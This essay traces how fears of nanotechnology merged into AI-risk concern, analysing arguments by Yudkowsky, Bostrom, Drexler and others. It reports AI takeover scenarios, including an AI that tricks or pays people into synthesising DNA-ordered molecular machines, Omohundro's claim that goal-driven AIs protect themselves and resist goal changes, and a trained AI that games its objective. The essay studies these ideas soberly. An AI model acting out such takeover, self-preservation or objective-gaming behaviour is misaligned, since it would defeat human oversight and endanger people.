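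People who joined this community later, in 2018 for example, found well-paid positions in AI safety, famous companies that took the subject seriously and almost nobody working on nanowar. Many of them had probably never compared the two dangers, because the community had already chosen to focus on AI. Thousands of people now worry about AI and only a handful about assemblers, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, since it partly reflects what donors were willing to pay for.

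## The view that the nanotechnology worry was absorbed into the AI worry

Many of the people who feared assemblers in 2000 could reply that they never stopped. They came to believe that AI would determine whether nanotechnology killed anyone, since a superintelligence could either protect people from molecular weapons or build its own. Making AI safe would therefore also deal with most of the danger of nanotechnology. This explanation has an advantage over those based on stalled engineering and lost funding, because the people concerned gave this reasoning at the time. Its main arguments were public by 2002, before any predicted date for assemblers had passed and before Congress passed the 2003 Act.

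### AI as a rescue

Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000. Most of it concerns software, fundraising and publicity, but its urgency comes from nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought that AI was the best way to create a greater-than-human intelligence, and that nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. "To avoid losing," he wrote, "we need to outrace nanotechnology." He set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, for a seed AI because he thought something more destructive would probably arrive if the work took longer, not because he thought 2010 was the most likely date.

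To work out which technology could arrive first, he estimated when each would arrive if work continued at its current pace and none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology even odds of arriving by 2012, then moved the date to 2010 or earlier after a run of reported breakthroughs and investments. He put AI at 2020, ten years behind nanotechnology, and uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, at 2040, thirty years behind. Because money and programmers could speed up AI fairly easily, he thought AI could catch up with nanotechnology but uploading could not.

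Yudkowsky chose AI because it might arrive in time to prevent nanowar, and its safety was hardly a factor. Some transhumanists preferred uploading because they thought a mind that started out human might be kinder. Yudkowsky doubted this, but argued that it didn't matter much, because a fight between the two camps would slow both and make nanowar more likely. He thought nobody was in a position to "be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get".

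His method for choosing between plans shows how fear of nanotechnology could justify a gamble. He imagined one action that leads to nanowar with a probability of 30% and to a Singularity with a probability of 50%, and another that leads to them with probabilities of 20% and 45%. The planner multiplies the probability of each future by its value and adds up the results. Yudkowsky left the example there, but it is easy to finish. Count a Singularity as 1, nanowar as 0, and a world in which neither has happened yet as *v*:

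$$0.50 + 0.20v \quad \text{against} \quad 0.45 + 0.35v$$

The action with less risk of war is better only if *v* is more than a third. Yudkowsky believed that the present state of the world was temporary and would end either in self-destruction or in better minds. Without intervention, he thought, nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world. For someone who believes this, *v* is low, so the sensible choice is to accept a greater risk of war in return for a better chance of AI.

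He also planned for losing the race. He proposed designing survival stations in advance, so that somebody could launch them into space soon after the first assembler was built. He also proposed writing a seed AI but running it only once nanotechnology had supplied an enormously powerful computer, which could make up for a mediocre design by searching far more possibilities. He called this the most effective preparation. He considered attaching tiny devices to the neurons of a human volunteer, but noted that devices able to work inside a body would be harder to make than weapons and would probably come later. He suggested a time capsule of AI research that could survive a nuclear war, since the survivors would face the same race again ten or fifty years later.

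Nearly all of these plans lead back to AI. The survival stations, for instance, only had to keep some people alive until one of them wrote an AI. The stations also looked unlikely to be ready in time. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, a message to den Otter, Yudkowsky (1999) guessed that military replicators would appear three months after nanotechnology, spacecraft after six months, shields against ordinary gray goo after a year and a working lunar colony after two years. He thought shields against military replicators would never appear.

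Yudkowsky had little basis for these guesses. He admitted that he couldn't find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, and that he could hardly imagine how a government, or he himself, would react to it. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note in which he called much of the plan obsolete, because he now thought a small private team might manage without an open-source industry around it. In the note, he did not withdraw anything he had said about nanotechnology.

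### Bostrom's argument about order

Bostrom made a more careful case in 2002, in the same paper that ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the likeliest sudden extinction. He recommended what he called "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Applied to nanotechnology and AI, his argument runs like this:

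1. Nobody can reliably ban a technology that is feasible and commercially valuable, but people can influence the order in which technologies arrive.
2. People will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, whatever they do.
3. A superintelligence that came first would reduce other dangers. It could advise on policy, and it would speed up nanotechnology so much that the period between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences would be shorter.
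4. Nanotechnology that came first would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence.
5. Therefore, it is better for superintelligence to come first.

His main exception was that nanotechnology might be worth having first if it is important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

A little algebra, which is not in Bostrom's paper, makes the structure easier to see. Let *s* be the chance that superintelligence ends in catastrophe, and *n* the chance that nanotechnology does so if it comes first. Let *n*′ be the smaller chance that nanotechnology does so when a superintelligence has already arrived and turned out well. The chance of surviving both technologies is:

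$$\text{AI first: } (1-s)(1-n') \qquad \text{nanotechnology first: } (1-n)(1-s)$$

The factor (1 − *s*) cancels from both sides. Even if superintelligence were extremely dangerous, it would be better to have it before nanotechnology, provided it made nanotechnology any safer. That is why Bostrom could worry about badly programmed superintelligence and still want superintelligence early.

But it cancels only if *s* is the same in both orders. Suppose that hurrying to finish AI first raises its risk from *s* to *s* + Δ, and that a good superintelligence would remove the danger of nanotechnology entirely. Then AI first is better only if

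$$\Delta < n(1-s)$$

If *s* is 0.5, Yudkowsky's "coinflip" in 1999, and *n* is 0.4, hurrying is worth it as long as it raises the danger of AI by less than 20 percentage points. If *n* is 0.02, the limit is one percentage point. The argument therefore supports hurrying only for people who think nanotechnology is both close and very dangerous.

### How well the premises hold up

Assemblers are an odd test of Bostrom's claim that bans don't work, because nobody banned them and they still didn't arrive. His claim was about feasible technologies with large commercial potential, and the early steps towards an assembler had few buyers. He also described how a coalition of states could delay assemblers by regulating them until defences were ready, pressing other countries to join and, as a last resort, attacking those that refused. He plainly disliked this option, which helps explain why a superintelligence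 that could quickly supply the defences looked attractive.

People will probably have to face superintelligence eventually, unless something else stops them first, but the date could still matter. With another twenty years, researchers might learn much more about how to give an AI reliable goals. Delay doesn't automatically help, though, because they would also have faster computers, which could make a careless project more dangerous. But a race almost always leaves less time for testing and makes it harder to stop when something looks wrong.

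Yudkowsky had seen part of this problem in August 1999, in an exchange with den Otter. He said that AI and nanotechnology were equally destructive as weapons, but that an AI "can have a conscience". Den Otter answered that nanotechnology was only "stupid goo", which people could trick or avoid, unlike a superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied that he was worried about deliberately developed weapons, not goo, and that people would have little more defence against those weapons than against a superintelligence. But he admitted that he might be worrying too little about people misusing AI, and suggested that any technology able to save the world might also be "capable of blowing it up two years earlier". He hoped that AI would jump from below human level to far above it too abruptly for anyone to misuse it. This hope did not address the danger of an AI that itself had bad goals, and he later gave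 up the race altogether.

The claim that superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period has more support. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom expected superintelligence to bring "explosive progress in all scientific and technological fields". Yudkowsky guessed that ordinary gray goo shields would come nine months after the first attack replicators. If research went ten times faster, that gap would shrink to about 27 days. But faster research helps only if a defence is possible. If Yudkowsky was right that no shield could stop replicators built as weapons, the superintelligence would have to stop anyone, anywhere, from ever building them. That goes well beyond the policy advice Bostrom mentioned, and few people in 2002 had thought about whether they would accept it.

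Nanotechnology might make the dangers of superintelligence worse, so Bostrom probably understated his case when he wrote that it would do little about them. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler estimated conservatively that atomically precise manufacturing could cut the power needed for a given computation by a factor of about a million. He described cheap arrays of billions of processors, each a few thousandths of a millimetre across. With such hardware, people could build an AI by brute force without understanding it well, much as Yudkowsky had proposed in his emergency plan. Even the exception for uploading is doubtful, because elsewhere in his paper Bostrom described an uploaded person who keeps improving their own mind, perfects nanotechnology and prevents everyone else from following.

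On the whole, the argument gives a good reason to prefer that AI arrive before nanotechnology, if nothing else changes. It gives a much weaker reason to hurry AI development, and the case for hurrying depended on an assembler arriving around 2010. As people stopped expecting one, AI became likely to come first without anyone racing to build it.

### Who has to want the harm

A second argument for concentrating on AI is that dangerous nanotechnology would have to be made on purpose. Drexler told Open Philanthropy in January 2015 that the technology carried no risk of large, unintended physical consequences. A nanofactory is industrial equipment, and it makes a dangerous product only if somebody chooses to make that product. According to Open Philanthropy, he said that nanotechnology had no technical safety research agenda like AI's. His main proposal was to build factories that could make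 only a narrow range of products, and he thought that ensuring people built only such factories was mainly a problem for institutions.

Gray goo therefore requires a highly skilled builder who wants to destroy everything, presumably including themselves, and very few people want that. The makers of a misdirected AI, by contrast, may only want more paperclips or the answer to a mathematical problem, and the AI causes the harm in pursuing the goal they gave it. Any capable developer could cause such an accident, including a well-meaning one.

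The asymmetry also explains how the two fears could merge. The weak point in the gray goo story was always the motive, because nobody who lives in the biosphere has a use for a machine that eats it. An AI that doesn't need a biosphere could have a use for such a machine. It might also be able to design one, which Freitas thought would take people a long and deliberate effort. Someone who found it far-fetched that people would build gray goo might reasonably take more seriously the idea that an AI would.

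This has limits, because one willing builder is enough, and Chris Phoenix thought somebody would probably try eventually. Bostrom also warned that the line between accident and intention can blur. People could in principle use nuclear technology only for peaceful reactors, but governments built large arsenals and kept them on hair-trigger alert, which created a risk of accidental war. Bostrom thought armies might use nanotechnology in ways that carried similar risks.

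The argument barely applies to nanowar. In the arms race that Drexler and Bostrom feared, each government may want only its own safety, and nobody has to want human extinction. In this respect nanowar is more like misdirected AI than like gray goo, and most of these writers had feared nanowar more than gray goo.

A superintelligence wouldn't necessarily end such a war either. If one government controlled it, that government would have the decisive lead its rivals feared. Bostrom's list of disasters also included a small group choosing the goals of the first superintelligence and using it to impose a repressive world government. People who work on AI can therefore include nanowar in their subject only if they work on who will control AI as well as on getting its goals right.

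### The 2015 review

Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) gave reasons other than AI for leaving nanotechnology alone. The foundation cared about both risks, so it might have cited AI if the AI worry had simply absorbed the older one. Nick Beckstead, who had worked with Drexler at Oxford, prepared the review as a "shallow investigation", the foundation's term for a brief look that helps it decide what to investigate further. He relied mainly on conversations with five people: Drexler, Phoenix, Moriarty, the physicist Richard Jones and the MIT researcher Adam Marblestone.

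They generally found it plausible that some form of the technology could work in principle, though Moriarty expected it to work with only a limited range of materials and Jones doubted that soft biological machines could lead to hard ones. Drexler and Phoenix thought that a version powerful enough to be dangerous might take less than a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer. The review followed Drexler in treating gray goo as something people would have to design deliberately. It was more concerned about weapons, and guessed that new kinds of drones and easily made centrifuges for enriching uranium would be among the most worrying.

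No programme followed. The review did not announce a decision, but its findings left a funder with little to do:

- Nobody had settled whether the technology was feasible, and policy research might have little effect until somebody did.
- Paying for laboratory work might bring the danger closer. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly, but Open Philanthropy was unsure whether faster progress would be desirable.
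- The experts thought it extremely unlikely that a sudden advance would surprise somebody who was watching closely, except perhaps if a government ran a secret project.

The review concluded that the technology "does not yet pose a significant risk". It compared the field with AI only in passing, noting that AI had research agendas for safety and this technology did not. It never argued that work on AI would address the risks of nanotechnology. The foundation also continued to consider the subject for a while. Open Philanthropy's *Dr. Adam Marblestone, MIT Synthetic Neurobiology Group and MIT Media Lab* (2016) records a later conversation with Marblestone and Drexler about a workshop on molecular 3D printing and funding for the field.

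The career advisers at 80,000 Hours reason similarly. Their *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* marks the problem as "sometimes recommended" and explains that low investment in the technology makes the problem less urgent. This reasoning is a much better fit for the view that the engineering stalled than for the view that AI absorbed the worry. The absorption view describes what Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought, but it doesn't seem to explain why later institutions spent so little on nanotechnology.

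### One or two percent without AI

Ben Snodin, a researcher with a relevant PhD who had spent about nine months of full-time work on the question, published the most explicit estimate in 2022. He put the chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2040, without transformative AI coming first, at 1–2%. By transformative AI he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He then estimated the chance that nanotechnology would arrive by 2040 after such an AI, by multiplying a 16% chance of transformative AI by that date, a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible at all, and a 40% chance that AI would lead to it in the time remaining:

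$$0.16 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 \approx 0.03$$

This gave a total of 4–5%, most of which came through AI. Snodin called the numbers very rough and unstable, and they are more useful for their structure than for their size. Anyone who now puts the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 80%, which is no longer an unusual view, gets 16% from the same sum without learning anything new about chemistry. (With more of the period left after AI arrives, the 40% should probably rise too.)

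The estimate also leaves little of the old reason to race to build AI. Even if nanotechnology were certain to kill everyone if it arrived before AI, a 2% chance of it arriving first would justify hurrying AI only if hurrying added less than one percentage point to a 50% risk from AI.

Snodin still wanted two or three people to spend at least half their time on nanotechnology strategy within three years, compared with at most half of one person's time over the previous five. He suggested identifying warning signs in advance and working out what people would do if they learned that the technology was ten years away. But he thought such work would probably be much less useful if transformative AI came first, because it's hard to plan for what happens after that. In practice, this absorbs the nanotechnology worry into the AI worry, because AI makes nanotechnology both more likely and harder to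 prepare for separately.

### Nanotechnology as something AI would bring

Yudkowsky had earlier argued that AI had to be developed before nanotechnology, but by 2008 he was warning that an AI might use nanotechnology as a tool. A software-only superintelligence would need some way to affect the physical world, and human factories are slow compared with a mind that thinks much faster than people do. Molecular nanotechnology was his usual example of how it might avoid relying on them. He expected a superintelligence with nanotechnology to be extremely useful if it had good goals, since it could solve almost any problem that consists of moving atoms or thinking creatively.

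This made nanotechnology a central part of the fear of AI, so old doubts about whether it was practical applied to the AI scenarios too. titotal investigated diamond mechanosynthesis in 2023 largely because stories of AI takeover kept mentioning it, and doubted that an AI could make it work quickly. Moriarty's group, after all, had trouble with tips and surfaces, and better theory would not have produced a clear image of diamond. An AI would also have to run experiments, though it could probably run many more of them at once. Defenders of the scenarios usually answer that nanotechnology is only an example, and that a superintelligence would use whatever worked best.

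Drexler also put AI before nanotechnology, but he was much more hopeful. In *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* (2024), he argued that the difficulty of designing proteins had held up his 1981 plan for forty years, and that AI had removed this obstacle. He still thought there was a long way to go, first in engineering protein systems and then in developing several more generations of materials and devices. He expected design to limit progress at each stage and AI to set the pace.

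Yet he told his readers that they could ignore all this for most practical purposes, because robotics, cheaper production and automated research would change the world in broadly the same direction, and sooner. "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary," Drexler wrote. Since he was the man who had made nanotechnology famous, this is probably the best single piece of evidence for the absorption view. But he was writing about what people could achieve, and said almost nothing about weapons. The passage shows that Drexler had come to see nanotechnology as a consequence of AI, but not that safe AI would make nanotechnology safe.

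Recent work on superintelligence separates those two questions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers what would follow if AI sped up research enormously. It lists nanotechnology among the new destructive technologies, beside bioweapons and drone swarms. AI takeover and takeover by the people who control the superintelligence are each separate items. Nanotechnology therefore remains a problem even if nobody loses control of an AI, because people could still use AIs they control to build terrible weapons and attack each other. This is nearly the original worry about nanowar, except that AI is now the reason to expect such a war soon.

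### Is the worry now impossible to refute?

A sceptic could find this too convenient. In 1999 the danger was that somebody would build an assembler within about fifteen years. Nobody did, and now the danger is that a superintelligence will build one, whenever superintelligence arrives. Another decade without assemblers wouldn't disprove the new claim, because believers could say that the AI wasn't yet good enough.

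The objection is fair against anyone who uses AI to defend the old forecasts. Yudkowsky's date of 2010 assumed the then-current rate of progress and no Singularity, so he was predicting what human researchers would do without help from a superintelligence. He and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology were both wrong, and that would still be true if AI produced an assembler in 2035.

The claim that superintelligence would soon lead to dangerous nanotechnology is a separate one. Bostrom relied on it in 2002, when most of his readers still expected assemblers to arrive on schedule, so it was not invented to excuse their failure to arrive. It could still be false. If no adequate set of reactions for building stiff molecular machines exists, no amount of intelligence will find one. Whether one exists is an open question, as the disagreement between titotal and Kokotajlo over diamond-like factories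 shows. Even if the reactions exist, the experiments might take decades however intelligent the experimenter is.

The claim can be partly tested before a superintelligence exists. If it is right, weaker AI should already be speeding up the parts of molecular engineering where design is the main difficulty, and in protein design it has. AI should next help researchers get from soft proteins in water to sturdier machines that can work without water, which nobody has done. If AI systems ran most of the world's chemistry laboratories for ten years and made rapid progress on drugs and materials but none on that step, there would be reason to be much less confident that a superintelligence would build assemblers in its first few months.

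## The case that choosing AI showed good judgement

By the mid-2010s, people who had once feared assemblers about as much as AI were putting nearly all their effort into AI. Their admirers say they treated superhuman AI as a practical danger when most AI researchers did not, and published their reasons long before any machine looked dangerous. On this view, they also gave up their own plans when they found a mistake in them, and moved their effort from a stalled technology to one that was advancing, as a good forecaster would.

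Much of this case is accurate, but it fits some of these people better than others. The reasons Yudkowsky gave for working on AI in 2000 differed from those he relied on in 2008.

### Ahead of the AI researchers

The idea was old. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge warned that such machines might cause human extinction. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) describes most thinking on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative, and quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe".

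Good had also hoped that people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980, and he later proposed a way to design an ethical machine. But when Yudkowsky and Bostrom took up the problem around 2000, very few other people were working on it. In a draft chapter on AI for the book that became *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on the topic to cite.

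The clearest evidence of what AI researchers thought comes from a panel that their main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up in 2008. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

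*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these fears wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and to explain why scientists felt comfortable. The chairs thought the biologists of 1975 had faced a much more urgent problem. They wrote that AI researchers openly found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing.

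The panel did want more research on how to check the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. It was not a survey, since the society's president had commissioned it and it was partly trying to calm the public. But Selman, one of its chairs, later described the mood in much the same way in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a talk. He recalled that panel members saw no great urgency and that the warnings had come from outside AI and seemed alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. Selman added that the field had not predicted the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on huge numbers of examples. Many researchers had moved away from neural networks altogether.

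These groups were roughly a decade early in fearing AI. That is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because they had also disregarded most chemists about assemblers, and on that question the experts' doubts have held up much better so far. People who habitually ignore experts will sometimes be ahead of them, so the groups' reasons for fearing AI are a better test of their judgement than how early they were.

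### What they argued before deep learning

In June 2001 the Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length plan for giving an AI good goals. Its first page carried an endorsement from Drexler, who wrote that the institute had begun to fill in one of the biggest blanks in the picture of humanity's future.

Yudkowsky argued that a safety engineer should plan for a more powerful AI than a cautious forecaster would predict. A company deciding whether a toll bridge will make money should assume half the expected traffic, but the bridge's engineer should assume ten times the expected traffic, much of it heavy lorries. He therefore planned for an AI that could start improving itself before it had general intelligence, reach superintelligence within weeks or hours, and have nanotechnology of its own. An AI that stayed friendly under those conditions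 would probably be safe running a city's traffic lights, but the reverse might not be true. He also thought a very rapid rise to superintelligence was the most likely outcome.

His argument about computing power has aged better. The faster the computer, the less its programmers need to understand about intelligence, because brute force can replace insight. But faster computers don't obviously make it easier to give an AI good goals. Let *g* be the skill of the best AI project, *A*(*c*) the skill needed to build an AI with computing power *c*, and *F* the skill needed to make it friendly. As computers improve, *A*(*c*) falls while *F* stays where it is. The dangerous period, in notation that Yudkowsky did not use, is when

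$$A(c) \le g < F$$

Yudkowsky concluded that Friendly AI should come soon after computers made any AI possible. He concluded that holding AI back while computers improved would make things worse, because somebody could then build an AI before anybody knew how to make it safe. This follows only if computing power grows faster than people's understanding of how to give an AI good goals, and he had no way to measure either.

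Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 book, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", adds arguments about motives, testing and speed. On motives, he pointed out that a superintelligence could presumably bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, because the superintelligence would also need a motive to bake them. Likewise, an AI that could cure cancer or kill everyone wouldn't necessarily do either. An AI's makers therefore have to give it good goals, since they can't count on intelligence to supply them.

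The behaviour of Bostrom's paperclip AI might follow from almost any goal. Burden and colleagues describe Steve Omohundro's proposal that an AI pursuing a goal will tend to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to that goal. The argument assumes the AI behaves like a rational agent maximising some quantity. Humans, the most generally intelligent creatures we know, don't clearly do this, so a highly capable AI might not either.

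Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with testing by retelling a story in which researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. They trained it on 100 photographs, half showing tanks and half showing empty forest, and it then classified another 100 correctly. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warned that the story might be untrue, but the type of failure was real. He then imagined an AI trained to make people smile. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by doing what its makers wanted, so it would work perfectly. Once it was too powerful for them to correct, it might cover the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

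The argument about speed uses the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by slowly stacking uranium and graphite. If each splitting atom causes fewer than one further split on average, the reaction dies out. If it causes more than one, the reaction grows. Yudkowsky thought an AI that improved itself might cross a similar line. Suppose each improvement leads to *k* more. The total number of improvements from one start is

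$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

which is about 1,667 when *k* is 0.9994. When *k* is 1.0006 the total has no limit. So slow, steady progress by researchers could lead to a sudden jump. But the comparison assumes that improvements don't get harder to find. If they do, *k* falls below one again and the growth stops, and nothing about uranium can tell us whether that will happen.

### AI and nanotechnology in the 2008 chapter

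Yudkowsky compared the two technologies in the same chapter. He still doubted that shields against nanotechnology would arrive before the weapons, since guns appeared centuries before bullet-proof vests and no shield can stop a nuclear explosion.

But he thought AI would remain dangerous even if people solved that problem. He imagined a benign international consortium that develops nanotechnology, prevents accidental releases and sets up defences against malicious replicators. Very powerful computers would be among its first and safest-seeming products. Somebody would then use one to build, by brute force, an AI with the wrong goals, and the consortium's safeguards would be useless against it. AI would also be harder to police. Making a nuclear bomb requires large, visible plants, whereas the raw material for AI was already in people's phones and dishwashers, and they lacked only the knowledge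 to build it.

He thought an AI could get nanotechnology quickly, too. In his scenario, the AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and gets someone it has paid or tricked to mix the vials that arrive by courier. The result would be a crude molecular machine that could build better ones. He guessed that this might take a week, which would feel like more than 19,000 years to a mind running a million times faster than ours.

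The chapter also gives a reason for a small group to choose AI. Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. Plans that need everybody's cooperation don't work, and plans that need a majority take decades. A plan that needs only a talented team and perhaps $100 million is much more realistic. Preventing an arms race with molecular weapons would take agreement between governments, but making the first superintelligence friendly might take only one good team, if that AI could then stop anyone from building a bad one. This was a sensible way to choose where to work, but the conclusion was also convenient for a researcher at a small AI institute.

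These early arguments differ in how much they depend on the design of the AI:

| Argument | Does it depend on how the AI is built? |
|---|---|
| Great ability does not guarantee good goals | No |
| A system can pass its tests and fail in new conditions | No, and it applies especially well to trained networks |
| Faster computers make AI easier to build but not safer | No |
| Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to protect itself | Only in that the AI must pursue goals consistently |
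| An AI could rewrite its own code and leap ahead within weeks | Largely, since it must understand its own design well enough to improve it |
| Mathematical proofs could keep an AI's goals stable as it changes itself | Yes, since a proof needs a precise description of the design |

One version of the argument that AI could leap ahead still holds if the AI's design changes, because an AI can also speed up the development of its successors by doing ordinary research, as a human engineer would. That process might take months or years.

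### From hurrying to warning

*The Plan to Singularity* called for building an AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky then started a paper about making AI friendly, which he expected to be short. In April 2001 he told the extropian list that the paper had grown to more than twice the length of the rest of his design for an AI (Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*).

By then he accepted that most kinds of unfriendly AI would cause human extinction, but he was still optimistic about avoiding them. He expected that making an AI friendly would take at most a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the project, so a careful team would not fall far behind a careless one. He opposed regulation, partly because he trusted that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle the problem well.

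Most of that optimism had gone by the time of the later chapter. Yudkowsky now called the task a technical challenge "of extreme difficulty" that somebody had to get right on the first try. He thought the problem was probably solvable, but that people would probably not get round to solving it in time. He saw the main danger as researchers wrongly believing that their AI would be friendly, which could describe his own position a few years earlier. When he announced the chapter, he asked people to replace any links to *Creating Friendly AI* with links to the new work.

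These documents place the change between June 2001 and August 2006. It probably came early in that period, because Yudkowsky considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, as Burden and colleagues note. They could not establish exactly when the Singularity Institute stopped trying to build AI and turned to safety. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's later aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

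New arguments seem to have caused the change, since it's hard to find new evidence that could have. No AI of the early 2000s came close to human ability or did anything alarming on a large scale. The chapter's main examples are a reactor from 1942, human evolution and an old story about tanks, all of which Yudkowsky could have used in 1999. The closest thing to new evidence was other people's plans for solving the problem. The story about smiling faces responds to Bill Hibbard, who had proposed in 2001 that engineers train machines to recognise human happiness and then make that happiness the machines' basic motive.

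Changing one's mind because of an argument suggests good judgement, particularly when the change is hard to make. Yudkowsky had co-founded an institute to build AI, and his new view meant that its original plan might have killed everyone. He also moved closer to the position of den Otter, whom he had spent a year arguing against. But he had reached his confident views of 1999 by thinking without experiments too, and nothing had happened since to show that his thinking had become more reliable. It is also a little suspicious that he still considered AI the most important subject in the world after his reason for thinking so had almost reversed.

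### Where the effort went

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute is a better example of shifting effort as the evidence changed. In its early years, according to Ough, it worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement but also studied a wide range of catastrophes. In the early 2010s, as machine learning advanced, Bostrom and his colleagues spent more time on AI and wound down most of the work on enhancement. Bostrom had been writing a book about catastrophic risks in general, but the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*.

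A good forecaster would have shifted attention from nanotechnology to AI. The institute's 2008 survey rated nanotechnology weapons and AI equally likely to cause extinction, and over the next few years AI produced results while mechanosynthesis on diamond did not. But Selman dates the change among AI researchers to about the same time, so noticing the trend didn't take unusual judgement. Bostrom's advantage was that he had been thinking about the subject for more than ten years and could publish a book on it just as other people became interested.

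The Singularity Institute didn't move its effort from nanotechnology to AI, because it had worked on AI since it started in 2000. It kept that focus, although it changed its mind about whether to build AI or guard against it. Its choice of AI may have been a good one, but it isn't an example of following the evidence.

### The deadline that failed

Yudkowsky first chose AI because he thought nanotechnology would destroy the world by about 2010 unless an AI prevented it. That forecast was wrong, so one objection to crediting his judgement is that he chose the right subject because of a mistaken belief.

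Defenders can reply that the case for working on AI soon stopped depending on the deadline. The arguments about motives, testing and computing power would be just as strong if nobody ever built an assembler. Many people also chose AI for its promise. A writer for the Foresight Institute compared humanity to children lost in a wood full of wolves and bears, and said that most powerful technologies were like giving the children guns, but a well-made AI would be like giving them an adult.

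The reply works for the later case but not for the original decision. People deserve credit for the reasons they had when they made a choice, and in 2000 Yudkowsky's main reason was a bad forecast about chemistry. He deserves more credit for finding better reasons within a few years and accepting that they counted against his own project.

### The wrong kind of machine

Yudkowsky expected a small team to write the seed AI. In the 2008 chapter, he called it "an extremely questionable assumption" that large computers would make AI possible, and he expected careful projects to manage without the supercomputers of their day. In the 2006 draft, he compared the early hopes for neural networks to alchemy.

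Deep learning succeeded in almost the opposite way. Its central ideas dated from the 1980s, but they needed far more computing power and data to work well. Burden and colleagues reproduce figures in which the computing used to train leading systems doubled about every two years until 2010, and in less than ten months after that. Selman took this as support for the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had argued that progress depended mainly on hardware. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) argued that people should rethink superintelligence using existing AI systems. Early writers had extrapolated from human minds because they had only rudimentary AI to study.

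The best reply is that Yudkowsky doubted that deep learning would work but described its dangers quite well. He warned that researchers might build an AI by combining methods that worked, without understanding how the whole system worked. He also warned that growing computing power would make this easier, and that trained networks might learn something other than what their makers intended. These warnings fit deep learning better than they fit a program that experts wrote line by line.

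Still, the mistake had serious consequences. A detailed plan for the goals of a self-rewriting program is of little use if the AI consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read. The mistake also led him to underrate regulation. He granted that governments might control a small set of very expensive computers, but saw little point in it, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". The largest AI systems turned out to need such computers, which gave governments something to control. In his route to nanotechnology, a superintelligence would work out how proteins fold and then order the vials. Instead, a specialised program largely solved the problem of predicting how proteins fold, years before any superintelligence existed.

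### Arguments that fit almost anything

The early arguments still applied after deep learning arrived, partly because they were so general. A sceptic could say they would have applied whatever happened. Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps in intelligence were likely, but he added that if none came, people could switch to making sure that most AIs were friendly. He also told readers not to expect much warning before AI arrived, so the lack of warning signs in 2008 didn't count against him either.

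This is a reasonable way to design a safety plan, because such a plan should work in many possible futures, but it deserves less credit as a forecast. But the arguments did rule some things out. They would look much worse if AIs reliably developed good goals as they became more intelligent, or if systems that behaved well in tests always continued to behave well afterwards. They would also look worse if more computing power made an AI's goals easier to set. The 2009 panel was comfortable about the long term without settling any of these questions.

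The arguments were much less useful for predicting timing. Someone could have accepted every general point in the 2008 chapter and still expected nanotechnology to arrive first, or expected neither technology before 2100. To conclude that AI was the more urgent problem, they would also have had to forecast how fast each field would advance, and Yudkowsky's published predictions of dates for both had been poor.

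## The case that AI was one lucky pick among many

On the unfavourable view, the extropians and their successors were right about AI only because they worried about so many speculative dangers that they were bound to be right about one eventually. They put dates on several of these dangers and got most of the dates wrong. When AI took off, they got credit for foresight. If chemists had built an assembler in 2012 while AI stalled, the same circle would now look prophetic about nanotechnology, and few people would remember what its members had said about AI.

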